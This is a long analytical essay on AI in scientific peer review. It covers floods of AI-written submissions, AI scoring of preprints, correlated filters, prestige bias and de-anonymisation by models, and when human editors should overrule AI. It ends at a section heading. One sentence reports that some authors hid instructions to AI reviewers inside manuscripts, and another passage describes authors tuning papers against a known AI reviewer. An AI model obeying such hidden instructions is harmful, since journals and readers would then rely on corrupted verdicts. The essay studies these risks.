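Something like this may have begun at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. *AI is flooding peer review* (Cohen) reports that submissions there rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If a conference in the example above received 42% more papers and the extra ones were all weak, the share of good papers among those it accepted would fall from 75% to 66%.

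The journal's editors used Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, to score 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. After ChatGPT's release, they invited authors to revise 11.9% of the papers with AI scores of up to 15%, but only 3.2% of those with scores of 70% or more. Few heavily AI-written papers were published, but to keep them out, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

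These figures don't show that AI makes papers worse. Authors with weak papers may use it more heavily, and editors may have reacted to the prose, since papers with higher AI scores were harder to read and contained more jargon. Much of the text probably came from older models such as GPT-4, and Pangram can be wrong about an individual paper. Claudine Gartenberg, a senior editor at the journal, blames the combination of AI and pressure to publish. Business schools that had responded most strongly to a ranking based on publication counts submitted more papers after ChatGPT arrived, and most of the increase came from papers that showed signs of AI writing.

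Reviewers at *Organization Science* use AI too, and more than 30% of the reviews now show signs of it. The editors' decisions correlated with human-written reviews but not with heavily AI-written ones, even though, according to Gartenberg, the editors didn't know which were which. The AI-written reviews may have contained correct criticisms, but they emphasised theory over data and evidently didn't help the editors choose.

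In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman describes how a surge in submissions can lead to even more submissions. More papers make reviewing noisier, which gives authors more reason to submit sloppy papers that might get in by luck. If reviewers judge 90% of weak papers correctly, and each conference decides independently, a weak paper submitted to three conferences in turn has a 27% chance of getting into one of them. If reviewers judge 70% correctly, the chance is 66%.

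### Scoring 57,455 preprints

If an AI system could reliably score every paper for importance, editors would have much less to read. Oded Rechavi, whose company makes the reviewing program qed, has tried this with biology preprints. According to The Scientist, his team scored 57,455 papers posted on the server bioRxiv between May 2025 and April 2026, and picked out the top 1%. The "QED Score" rates the originality and validity of a paper's findings, and the program isn't given the authors' names, institutions or countries.

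The team first found that the scores of almost 3,000 published papers correlated positively with the rank of the journals that accepted them. This is weak support for the scores, because journal rank comes from the same human filter that they are supposed to improve on. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021) cite evidence that high-ranking journals retract more papers and publish more exaggerated effects than low-ranking ones, and that papers in high-ranking journals don't seem methodologically sounder.

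The second test was better. The team paired high-scoring papers from low-ranking journals with low-scoring papers from high-ranking ones. Experts chose the better paper in each pair and were told not to check where either had appeared. They chose the high-scoring paper 75% of the time. If that result holds up, the score is a better guide than journal rank when the two clearly conflict. The test didn't measure whether the score can separate papers of similar quality, or whether the papers the experts preferred will turn out to matter.

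Rechavi's company also has an interest in the result, which it published as a white paper. One of the experts, the geneticist Bluma Lesch, had a preprint in the top 1%. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich with no connection to the company, thinks the score probably captures one dimension of a paper's value. He accepts, though, that scientists need a proxy of this kind because they can't read everything. Rechavi says the score should complement peer review rather than replace it.

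It is even less clear whether models can recognise important work that breaks with a field's habits. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Respondents at AAAI-26 complained about the AI reviews' judgement of novelty, and the AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* covered a narrower range of judgements than human ones. Wang and colleagues list novelty among the things that still take a lot of effort to assess, even though AI has made papers and reviews easy to produce. But none of this shows that models are harder on novel papers than human referees, who have themselves rejected important work, such as Waterston's on gases.

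A fair test needs new papers, because a model given famous papers that journals had first rejected would probably know from its training that they were famous. Researchers could leave the QED Scores as they are and check in 2033 whether the top 1% had been more influential than the papers that human reviewers preferred. They would have to allow for readers who had found the top 1% through the scores.

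### One filter for every journal

Suppose a good paper goes to three journals in turn, and each journal wrongly rejects 20% of good papers. If the journals make their mistakes independently, all three reject the paper only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three use the same AI reviewer and it gives the same verdict each time, they all reject the paper 20% of the time, which is 25 times as often, even though each journal is as accurate as before.

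Independent mistakes also help weak papers get published. If each journal wrongly accepts 20% of weak papers, a persistent author will get one into one of three independent journals 49% of the time, compared with 20% if the journals share a filter. The shared filter keeps out more bad work, but also more good work.

Which mistake is worse depends on how science makes progress. Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* calls science a "strong-link problem", in which progress depends on the number of good papers, however many bad ones there are, because readers quickly learn to ignore the bad ones. If that is right, independent filters are better. The strong-link view is more plausible for pure mathematics than for medicine, where a doctor may act on a bad paper before anyone corrects it.

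Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues, many of them leading conferences. If those conferences had all filtered papers the way NeurIPS did, most of these papers would have needed substantial changes to be accepted.

In practice, filters are only partly independent. Human reviewers in one field share fashions and prejudices. Journals could choose AI systems from different companies, but this wouldn't remove the risk, given the overlap that Kim and colleagues found.

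Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. An AI model that slightly undervalued experiments with negative results could keep nearly all the borderline ones out of a field, whereas human committees with varied tastes would let some through. Journals could restore some of that variety by choosing at random among papers with similar scores. Heesen and Bright cite a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which a scientific community did better with more randomness than when it constantly tried to publish only the best work.

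### Revising against a known reviewer

If a journal relies on a publicly available model to judge manuscripts, authors can test their manuscripts on it as often as they like, which they usually can't do with human referees. Wang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which researchers used repeated feedback from an AI evaluator to get manuscripts better assessments.

Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 10% of weak papers, and each rewrite is an independent attempt to pass. After ten attempts, 65% of weak papers will have passed at least once, and their authors will know which version to submit. In the example with 10,000 submissions, nearly 4,900 weak papers would get in along with virtually all of the 2,500 good ones. The share of good papers among those accepted would fall from 75% to 34%. The conference gets 44% with reviewers who are right only 70% of the time, because authors can't consult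 them beforehand. Real rewrites of the same paper wouldn't be independent, so ten of them would probably do less damage. But Baumann and colleagues paid only about 25 cents per rewrite, so authors could afford hundreds.

Much of this revision is legitimate. If authors add a missing control experiment in response to an AI review, the feedback has improved the paper. The filter fails when authors can raise the score without adding evidence. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

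A journal could keep its model and instructions secret and change them often. Hullman doubts that any design would be safe for long, because no short checklist separates good science from bad. She distinguishes checks for basic integrity, such as whether the references exist, from what she calls epistemic filters, which judge quality by signs such as statistical significance or preregistration (publishing a study's plan before carrying it out). Invented references are always a fault, but a study without preregistration may be excellent exploratory work. If journals reward such signs, authors will produce more of them and put less effort into work that earns no credit, such as better theory.

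Hullman wants developers of AI reviewing tools to say exactly what they think each sign indicates, and for which decision, so that researchers can argue about the trade-offs before a journal adopts the tool. She doesn't want journals to ban AI from reviewing. Checklists for human reviewers create similar incentives, but a model can apply one the same way to every submission, so authors have more reason to write papers to satisfy it.

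### Publishing first and filtering afterwards

Heesen and Bright think journals should stop deciding what gets published. Under their proposal, authors would post a paper on an open archive when they thought it was ready, and it would then count as published. Journals would curate papers that were already public, and could still use reviewers to choose them. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this.

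Heesen and Bright judge their proposal by whether it would help scientists produce more knowledge in less time. Other researchers could build on a result without waiting months for a journal's decision. Scientists would review the papers they thought worth their time, and a small group of editors would have less power over what others read. They claim that on every point they consider, the evidence either favours their proposal or favours neither system.

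Heesen and Bright doubt that readers would lose a useful filter without peer review. They argue that almost any paper can pass review somewhere, so readers learn little from the fact that a paper was published. Readers would have to rely on journal rank, and Heesen and Bright find no good evidence that it tracks quality. They also argue that reviewers disagree too much to be detecting any common merit. They doubt that even a perfect ranking would be the best guide to what to read, because scientists need whichever combination of papers advances their own projects.

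The argument from reviewers' disagreement is overstated. At NeurIPS, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, so the reviewers were detecting something in common. The argument that readers have different needs is stronger, since an engineer who designs greenhouses may need the glue paper more than anything in this year's *Nature*.

Heesen and Bright are less sure about what would happen to unknown authors. Publishing in a prestigious journal sometimes wins them readers, and without that help people might pay even more attention to scientists who were already famous. But reviewers may favour famous authors too, and nobody knows which system gives famous authors the bigger advantage.

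In *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), Darrell Rowbottom replies that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of switching systems, the ways in which review before publication can prevent bias, and the harm from the larger number of papers that would appear. AI has made the last objection more serious. Without a filter, the flood of weak papers in the earlier example would increase the number readers face from 10,000 to 20,000 and reduce the share of good ones from a quarter to an eighth. Readers can ignore bad papers only if they can recognise them quickly, and AI can remove some of the usual warning signs, such as clumsy English.

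In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (2025), Arvan, Bright and Heesen argue that a crowd of readers would sort papers better than a journal's referees. They expect posted papers to attract more reviewers on average, and larger groups to judge better. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote of three reviewers is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 92% of the time.

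However, an average can hide an uneven distribution. If 1,000 people comment on one famous paper and nobody comments on 99 others, the average is still ten reviewers per paper. *Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller, 2025) raises a different problem. It shows that in a community whose established members favour work that agrees with their own, a revolutionary idea's chance of publication falls towards zero as the number of reviewers grows. For instance, if each reviewer has a 40% chance of supporting such a paper, the chance of winning a majority is 35% with three reviewers, 25% with eleven and only about 2% with 101.

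Under Heesen and Bright's proposal, a revolutionary paper would at least be public, so a later reader could find it. Waterston wouldn't have needed Rayleigh to get his work into print. Filtering after publication makes mistakes less harmful, because a misjudged paper loses some readers but stays in the literature.

This also makes it a safer place to use AI. A model could read every new paper within minutes, including those by unknown authors that no crowd would notice, and select papers to suit each reader. The greenhouse engineer could ask for everything on adhesives in damp air, even if the rest of the field cared little about it. But if everyone sorted the archive by the same score, a paper with an undeservedly low score would have hardly any readers, even though it was public.

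## Credentialing: certifying papers and researchers

On the credentialing account, peer review exists to give papers a mark that others can rely on without reading them. When a CV lists an article in a refereed journal, a hiring committee can assume somebody competent has examined the work, even if nobody on the committee could have done so.

Acceptance by a journal usually serves as both a filter and a credential, but preprints can separate the two. Suppose the glue team posts its paper online, and everyone who studies adhesives in damp air reads it within a month. A year later, a journal accepts it unchanged. The acceptance is no use to these readers as a filter, because they have already read the paper. But the doctoral student who made the measurements can now list a refereed publication, and the team's funder can count one more result from its grant. Many computer scientists are in a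 similar position. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found that 37.8% of the papers that ICLR 2026 accepted or rejected were publicly available as preprints before review began.

### Who relies on the mark

Committees that decide on jobs, promotions and grants usually ignore preprints and wait for the peer-reviewed version, Rechavi told The Scientist. A committee with 200 applicants can't read all their papers, and most of its members work on other topics. People further from the research also use peer review as a credential. In American federal courts, judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony may consider whether the work was peer reviewed, although that alone doesn't settle the matter. Journalists often warn readers when a study hasn't been peer reviewed. Doctors rarely have time to check a trial's statistics before they act on it.

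A doctor or judge wants to know whether a paper is sound, while a hiring committee wants to know whether its author is good at research.

Zuckerman and Merton, in *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* (1971), class referees with teachers, arts critics and sports coaches as "status-judges", who assess other people's performance and so influence who gets rewarded. By recommending publication, they write, referees "in effect certify the paper as a contribution". Zuckerman and Merton think this certification matters most to readers outside the paper's specialty. Someone who works on the same problem can judge the paper unaided, perhaps better than the referee did, but a researcher in a neighbouring field who only wants to use the result has to trust someone else's judgment. Specialists benefit too, because they would soon lose enthusiasm for research if they had to recheck everything they built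 on.

In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, Recht writes that ICML will approve a random subset of its submissions as "papers acceptable to go on one's CV". "Random" is an exaggeration, since the two NeurIPS committees agreed more often than chance would predict. Even if acceptance depends partly on luck, several acceptances together can be informative. Suppose half of all researchers are strong, and a conference accepts 40% of strong researchers' papers and 15% of weak researchers' papers. If someone's only submission is accepted, there is a 73% chance that they are strong. If they submit two papers and both are accepted, the chance is 88%, provided the two decisions were independent. If one AI reviewer judged both papers and favored that author's style, the second acceptance would add much less evidence.

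Recht's essay dismayed one reader, who began doing machine learning research during a master's degree in India. The reader wrote that researchers there treat acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML as a high honour and can't afford the computing power that big laboratories use. A researcher who can't point to a famous employer as evidence of ability may have only an accepted paper, and would lose most if acceptance became worthless.

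### Why a credential has to cost something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a qualification can be informative even if people learn nothing useful while earning it, an idea economists call signalling. Employers can't observe ability directly, but they can see who has the qualification. As Kurlat and Scheuer summarise the condition, the qualification must be harder for less productive workers to obtain. If the reward is worth the effort for strong candidates but not for weak ones, only the strong will get the qualification, and employers can tell them apart.

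Suppose a university hires only people with accepted papers, and any candidate would work up to 12 months to get the job.

| Situation | Cost to a strong candidate | Cost to a weak candidate | Who meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, one paper required | 6 months | 24 months | Only the strong |
| AI helps everyone, one paper required | 1 month | 2 months | Everyone |
| AI helps everyone, seven papers required | 7 months | 14 months | Only the strong |
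| AI removes the difference, seven papers required | 7 months | 7 months | Everyone |

In the second situation, the university learns nothing about a candidate from a paper, because weak candidates now find it worth writing one too. Faster writing alone wouldn't cause this. If AI had cut the time needed to one month for strong candidates but only to 14 months for weak ones, a paper would separate them as well as before, and strong candidates would spend less time writing it.

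The university can also tell strong candidates from weak ones again by asking for seven papers. But strong candidates then work for seven months instead of six, and reviewers have seven times as much to read. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), who similarly conclude that strong candidates can still distinguish themselves when AI does some of the work, but that they bear a heavier burden. If AI makes papers equally easy for everyone to produce, asking for more papers won't help the university identify strong candidates.

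### Cheaper papers, and reviewers that authors can consult

AI can make it easier both to write a paper and to get it past reviewers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that a coherent manuscript used to be hard to prepare, which made it a weak signal of effort. It cites an experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time people spent on professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the results by 18%.

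Similar signals have already weakened in the job market. According to *The Verification Bottleneck*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that tailored applications became less informative once generative AI could help write them, and that employers became worse at identifying stronger workers. But a cover letter requires only writing, while the glue team still has to spend months measuring glue. The credential should therefore lose the most value in theoretical and computational fields, where AI can produce much more of a paper's content. It should also lose more value at journals that reward what the economist Glenn Ellison called craftsmanship, the quality of a paper's presentation rather than the importance of its contribution.

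The economist Luis Garicano expects that if journals use an AI referee that authors can also run, authors will run it before submitting, so the journal's referee "will find nothing new". *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) formalizes his remark in a mathematical model. In the model, authors who are least confident in their papers pay for help first. This raises the pass rate of bad papers by at least as much as that of good ones, so acceptance becomes a weaker sign of quality. The model does not count any real improvement that the help makes to the papers.

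Human reviewers can also weaken the credential by letting AI do their work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models reviewers who can use AI to produce plausible reports without evaluating the paper. In the model, once AI is capable enough, reviewers' effort collapses suddenly and editors learn less from the reports. Hakobyan concludes that editors should then try to detect AI use and lower their acceptance standards, since higher standards would only make authors polish their papers more. A journal that openly used a good AI reviewer could avoid this problem, but its authors could still practise on the same AI.

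Whether practice ruins a credential depends on what people have to do to pass. Learner drivers can practise on the exact roads where they will take their test, and a licence still means something because they have to drive well to pass. If the glue team runs the journal's AI reviewer ten times and corrects a genuine error each time, the published paper has ten fewer errors, and a court or a doctor can rely on it more. But the hiring committee can no longer tell whether the team could have found those errors itself, so AI could make peer review worse at certifying researchers even while improving how well it certifies papers.

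The benefit to papers disappears if authors can satisfy the reviewer by changing the wording, which was enough to raise scores in Baumann and colleagues' experiment. The harm to hiring is also limited if employers want people who can produce good papers with AI, since a paper is still evidence of that ability. But it doesn't distinguish candidates if nearly all of them have the ability. A committee could instead ask candidates to defend the choices in a paper face to face, though that takes time, which the credential was supposed to save. An AI rating of the paper wouldn't solve this problem. Beltrao, who thinks the QED Score might be a useful guide to preprints, told The Scientist that such a reduced metric should not be used to evaluate careers.

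### Do reviewers certify the paper or the author's reputation?

If reviewers favour papers by famous people, an acceptance partly reflects what the committee already knew from the authors' names and employers. Zuckerman and Merton looked for such favouritism at the *Physical Review*, where referees knew who the authors were. Between 1948 and 1956, the journal accepted 90% of single-author papers by the most eminent physicists, 86% by an intermediate group and 73% by everyone else.

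Eminent physicists may have written better papers. Referees recommended acceptance in 58% to 60% of their judgements, whether they ranked above, below or level with the author. The most eminent physicists over 50 had 80% of their papers accepted, slightly less than the 83% for the least eminent physicists in their twenties. But editors decided on 87% of the most eminent group's papers without consulting an outside referee, compared with 58% of the least eminent group's, so the referees' even-handedness isn't evidence that the editors were fair.

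Experiments can rule out differences in quality by changing only the name on a paper. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, asked researchers to review a paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. When reviewers saw only the little-known author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only the laureate's. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tomkins and colleagues of a computer science conference, where showing names to reviewers multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from leading companies. An even chance of that recommendation would rise to about 62% with a famous author and 68% with a leading company.

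Models can also favor well-known authors. Zhao and colleagues gave five recent models 600 ICLR papers and described each paper's author as little known, mid-career, or well known with over 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the author was well known. Human reviewers at ICLR also gave better-known authors higher scores, and the advantage was slightly larger when a preprint had revealed the authors' names. The difference was 0.06 to 0.19 points over the full range of institutional reputation.

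This doesn't show that the models are more biased than people, because nobody has yet given people and current models the same papers with the same names attached. The researchers told the models about the author, while the human reviewers would have had to find the preprint. Zhao and colleagues regard their figure for human reviewers as an upper limit, because authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions.

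Other tests of models have found different amounts of bias. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling a model that a paper came from a "world-leading lab" raised its score by 0.25 points on average, while "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prestigious names made no clear difference to the scores given by either of two open-weight models. One model's scores averaged 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones.

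A model can favor papers from higher-ranked universities even when its final scores rarely show it. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models on 252 papers, attributing each paper to authors at higher- and lower-ranked universities. One small model, Ministral 8B, gave both versions of an accepted paper the same whole-number score in 94.2% of comparisons. The researchers then averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model had assigned to it. By this measure, the version from the higher-ranked university scored higher in 68.6% of comparisons, and the version from the lower-ranked one did in 26.6%. A slight preference seldom changes the final score, but it could decide a borderline case.

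Removing authors' names is the obvious remedy, but reviewers may still recognise who wrote a paper. Samuel Goudsmit, who edited the *Physical Review*, objected in 1967 that a competent referee could tell at a glance where a paper came from. Models can do this too. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, without internet access, identified who had really written six of ten papers before the researchers disguised the titles and abstracts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author for 46% of papers published after its training ended.

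Models mostly recognise people who have published a lot, so removing names works worst for the authors most likely to benefit from prestige. But Desai and colleagues explicitly asked the model who had written each text. A model that can name an author when asked may not do so when told only to review the paper, or may not let the author's identity affect the score. Anonymity can help even when it is optional. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* studied a policy at IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, that encouraged authors to remove their names but did not require it. More prestigious first authors were less likely to remove theirs, but the policy still improved reviews and acceptance rates for less prestigious authors.

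A model is much easier to audit for prestige bias than a human reviewer is. Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 model responses about ten papers while changing the authors' names and universities. This test wouldn't work on a volunteer, who would notice the second copy of the same paper. When two anonymous volunteers review a paper, no one can tell whether a particular author's name affected their judgment. A journal could run a test like this before adopting a model, publish the result, and choose another model if the bias was too large. It would have to repeat the audit whenever the model changed.

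### Would people trust a mark from an AI reviewer?

Even a fair and accurate credential is useless if nobody trusts it. The available surveys suggest that many researchers would be uncomfortable with AI reviews. In August 2025, IOP Publishing surveyed authors and reviewers about AI in peer review. According to Digital Scholarship's *Reviewers Increasingly Divided on the Use of Generative AI in Peer Review* (2025), 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their paper, and 42% if a reviewer used it to augment one. Yet 41% expected AI to have a positive effect on peer review and 37% a negative one, and 32% had used it for their own reviews.

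These percentages are shaky because only 348 of the 30,570 people invited replied (IOP Publishing, *AI and Peer Review 2025*, 2025), and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. The question was also about reviews of the respondents' own papers, and an author may resent a machine's criticism but still trust another team's paper that the same machine has checked. The survey doesn't show how judges, journalists or patients would react.

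People who rely on the "peer reviewed" label may already be relying on AI without knowing it. NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI* reports a survey in which most researchers said they couldn't tell whether journals used AI in editorial work or production. Readers who assume that two experts read a paper closely, and later learn that a chatbot wrote both reports, may trust the journal less than if it had told them from the start. A journal could label each paper with the system that reviewed it, the checks that system ran and the editor who accepted the result. A doctor could then see whether anyone had examined a trial's data, which the "peer reviewed" label alone doesn't show.

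Some people may trust a journal's certification only if a named person vouches for it. But ordinary peer review seldom tells readers who the reviewers were. Readers see the journal's name and perhaps the editor's, and a journal could still provide both if AI wrote the reports.

Reviewers may not stay anonymous for much longer. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from ICML 2020. Unlike an AI reviewer, a young researcher has a career that a powerful author could damage. If they expect to be identified this way, they may hesitate to recommend rejecting that author's paper, and an acceptance would then be a weaker credential.

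## Does better judgement make human decisions unnecessary?

The organisers of AAAI-26 gave every paper an AI review but left every decision to people. If AI systems come to judge papers better than any expert, conferences and journals will need a reason to keep doing that. The argument that they have none rests on four premises:

1. A publication decision aims at the correct verdict.
2. Humans hold decision authority because they judge papers best.
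3. AI systems will exceed the best human experts.
4. Humans who override those systems will then make decisions less accurate.

If all four premises are true, humans do not need to keep the authority to make publication decisions. The first two premises are about the purpose of these decisions and what entitles someone to make them. The other two are about accuracy, so evidence and arithmetic bear on them more directly.

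### Who makes this argument?

No published author appears to defend all four premises together. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout come closest, although their subject is expert judgement in general. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), they argue that experts making high-stakes decisions should sometimes "hand their caseload over to a simple formula" and accept its answer. This amounts to premises 3 and 4 for predictions where a formula has already outperformed the experts.

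People who write about peer review have been more cautious. King and Worthington observe that earlier scholars had at most recommended AI as a supplement to human reviews. Their own results led them to sketch bigger changes, but in the scheme Turner describes, an editor still makes the final decision. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) lists total automation among four roles AI could play, but as a possibility whose benefits and harms people should discuss.

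James Zou, a computer scientist who studies AI reviewing, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that humans must make the final editorial decisions. He adds that this "might evolve" as AI improves, so he seems to think human authority depends at least partly on how well AI performs. *Rejoinder* (2026), which discusses an experiment in which ICML authors ranked their own papers, is firmer. It accepts AI tools as a way to make reviews more complete but not as "independent judges of acceptability", because humans should stay responsible for scientific judgement.

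### Better reports and better verdicts

Most of the evidence that AI outperforms experts is about finding errors and writing reports. The best model found far more of the errors planted in clinical trial papers than human reviewers did, but it might be only slightly better at deciding what to publish, since most of the human reviewers of one such paper rightly recommended rejection. King and Worthington's comparison of AI with paid experts didn't test judgements about whether to publish either.

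Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, and ask whether a system is reliable enough for the authority it receives. A system that privately advises authors has almost no authority, while one that screens out submissions has a lot.

Sahu and colleagues did test verdicts, and their best system matched ICLR's decisions slightly less often than the average human reviewer. They found their system weak at judging theoretical contributions and the novelty of methods, so they recommend leaving complex evaluative judgements to experts. Zou also considers AI weaker at judging novelty and significance than at finding checkable errors. Neither assessment covers the newest models.

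Premise 3 is a prediction, though, so today's weaknesses don't refute it. AI systems have improved so quickly at finding errors that it would be rash to rule out similar progress on verdicts. A more lasting difficulty is that premise 3 could come true without anyone being able to tell. If a system would accept the glue paper but the journal rejects it, nobody finds out what the paper would have achieved in that journal. The problem is worst for verdicts on importance, which are harder to test than verdicts on soundness.

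Nobody has shown that human editors' verdicts on importance are accurate either. At NeurIPS, reviewers' scores barely predicted which accepted papers people would cite, which suggests that editors' verdicts may be easy to improve on. Premise 3 is therefore plausible, and will probably come true first for judgements of soundness in fields where the manuscript contains most of the evidence.

### How often is the human right?

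Suppose a paper can only be accepted or rejected, and one of those verdicts is correct. A system is right with probability *a* and an editor with probability *h*. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, only the editor is right with probability *h*(1 − *a*), and only the system is right with probability *a*(1 − *h*). The editor is therefore right in this share of their disagreements:

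*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

Suppose a system and an editor judge the same 1,000 papers, and the system is right 90% of the time and the editor 80%. Both are right on 720 papers and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, where the system is right on 180 and the editor on 80, or 31%. If the editor always overrides the system, the journal makes 800 correct decisions instead of 900.

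The better the system, the worse the editor's chances. The table keeps the editor at 80%.

| System's accuracy | Editor right when they disagree | System's chance of being right, relative to the editor's |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 41% | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 31% | 2.25 times |
| 95% | 17% | 4.75 times |
| 99% | 4% | 24.75 times |

These percentages assume that the system and the editor make errors independently, but the editor is at a disadvantage however their errors overlap. Out of every 1,000 papers, the 90% system is right in 100 more disagreements than the editor. If they never make the same mistake, the editor is right in 100 of 300 disagreements, or 33%. If the system errs only on papers that the editor also gets wrong, the editor is never right when they disagree.

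So premise 4 holds for an editor who overrides the system whenever the two disagree. But editors can override selectively. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a theorem about when this works. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision follows their shared judgement whenever they agree. The combination is then more accurate than the AI alone if and only if more than half of the human's overrides are right.

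If the editor overrides the system on only 40 of the 1,000 papers and is right about 28 of them, the journal makes 916 correct decisions. If the editor is right about 12, it makes 884. To improve on the system, the editor needs some sign of which disagreements to insist on. If the system is 90% accurate, that sign must be more than 2.25 times as common when the editor is right as when the system is right. If the system is 99% accurate, the sign must be almost 25 times as common, and a vague feeling of confidence is unlikely to be that informative.

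### Seventy years of experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing experts with mechanical rules long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or statistical formulas made better predictions from psychological data. He concluded that the comparisons available at the time, about 20 of them, strongly favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology and with answering many objections to asking it.

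Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of mechanical methods, such as formulas, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two did about equally well in the rest, so a formula usually did about as well as a clinician or better.

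Doctors have done better at diagnosis than that record suggests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies, but in those, prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. A rule that missed fewer cases of a disease generally also classified fewer people as free of it.

A formula gives the same weight to the same evidence every time, and that advantage would carry over to peer review. About half of the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores came from individual opinion. But researchers could usually check these formulas against outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, and a journal has no comparable record of which papers it should have published. Bishop and Trout's advice makes sense when a formula has a proven record, and no AI system has one for publication decisions.

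Meehl allowed an exception, known as the "broken leg" case. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula, because you have a decisive fact that it lacks, rather than a different opinion about the facts it includes.

An editor might know, for instance, that the manufacturer has recalled the humidity sensor the glue team used. With a fixed formula, the editor could only override the result. With a language model, the editor can usually add the recall notice to the manuscript and ask for a new verdict, so facts the model lacks often no longer require an override. An override may well be right when the facts are harder to share, such as a confidential misconduct inquiry or another laboratory's unpublished failure to repeat the experiment.

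An editor who finds a paper exciting can treat that excitement as a special circumstance every time, so the exception can easily become the norm. A useful check is whether the editor can name a fact that the system didn't have, such as that the sensor was recalled. A prediction that the paper will be a landmark is not such a fact.

### Teams that do worse than the AI alone

Experiments that pair people with AI show how well people choose when to override it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of scores.

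Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI to begin with (0.46), but adding a human made the results worse when the AI was better (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an editor would.

In one of the experiments, people used the same kind of interface for different tasks. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone reached 55%, and people with the AI's help reached 69%. When classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

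Most of these experiments predate current language models. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which draws on 420 papers. People with AI still did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

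AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses also slightly exaggerate the teams' losses, because they compare each team with whichever of the human and the AI scored higher, and when two scores are close, the higher one has probably benefited from luck. This is unlikely to explain the large losses that the 2024 analysis found when the AI was better than the human, since their scores were often far apart.

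*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats the 2024 result as a warning for research and says that any joint human–AI system needs rules for when to accept an AI recommendation automatically. Other researchers think the experiments underestimate people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. Teams tended to do better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right, though the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with better team results when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't.

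Editors rarely get this feedback. If they reject a good paper, it appears elsewhere a year later and they may never notice. If they accept a bad one, other researchers may ignore it without saying why. An editor could therefore overrule a system for years without learning whether doing so helped.

### What clinicians did when an AI disagreed

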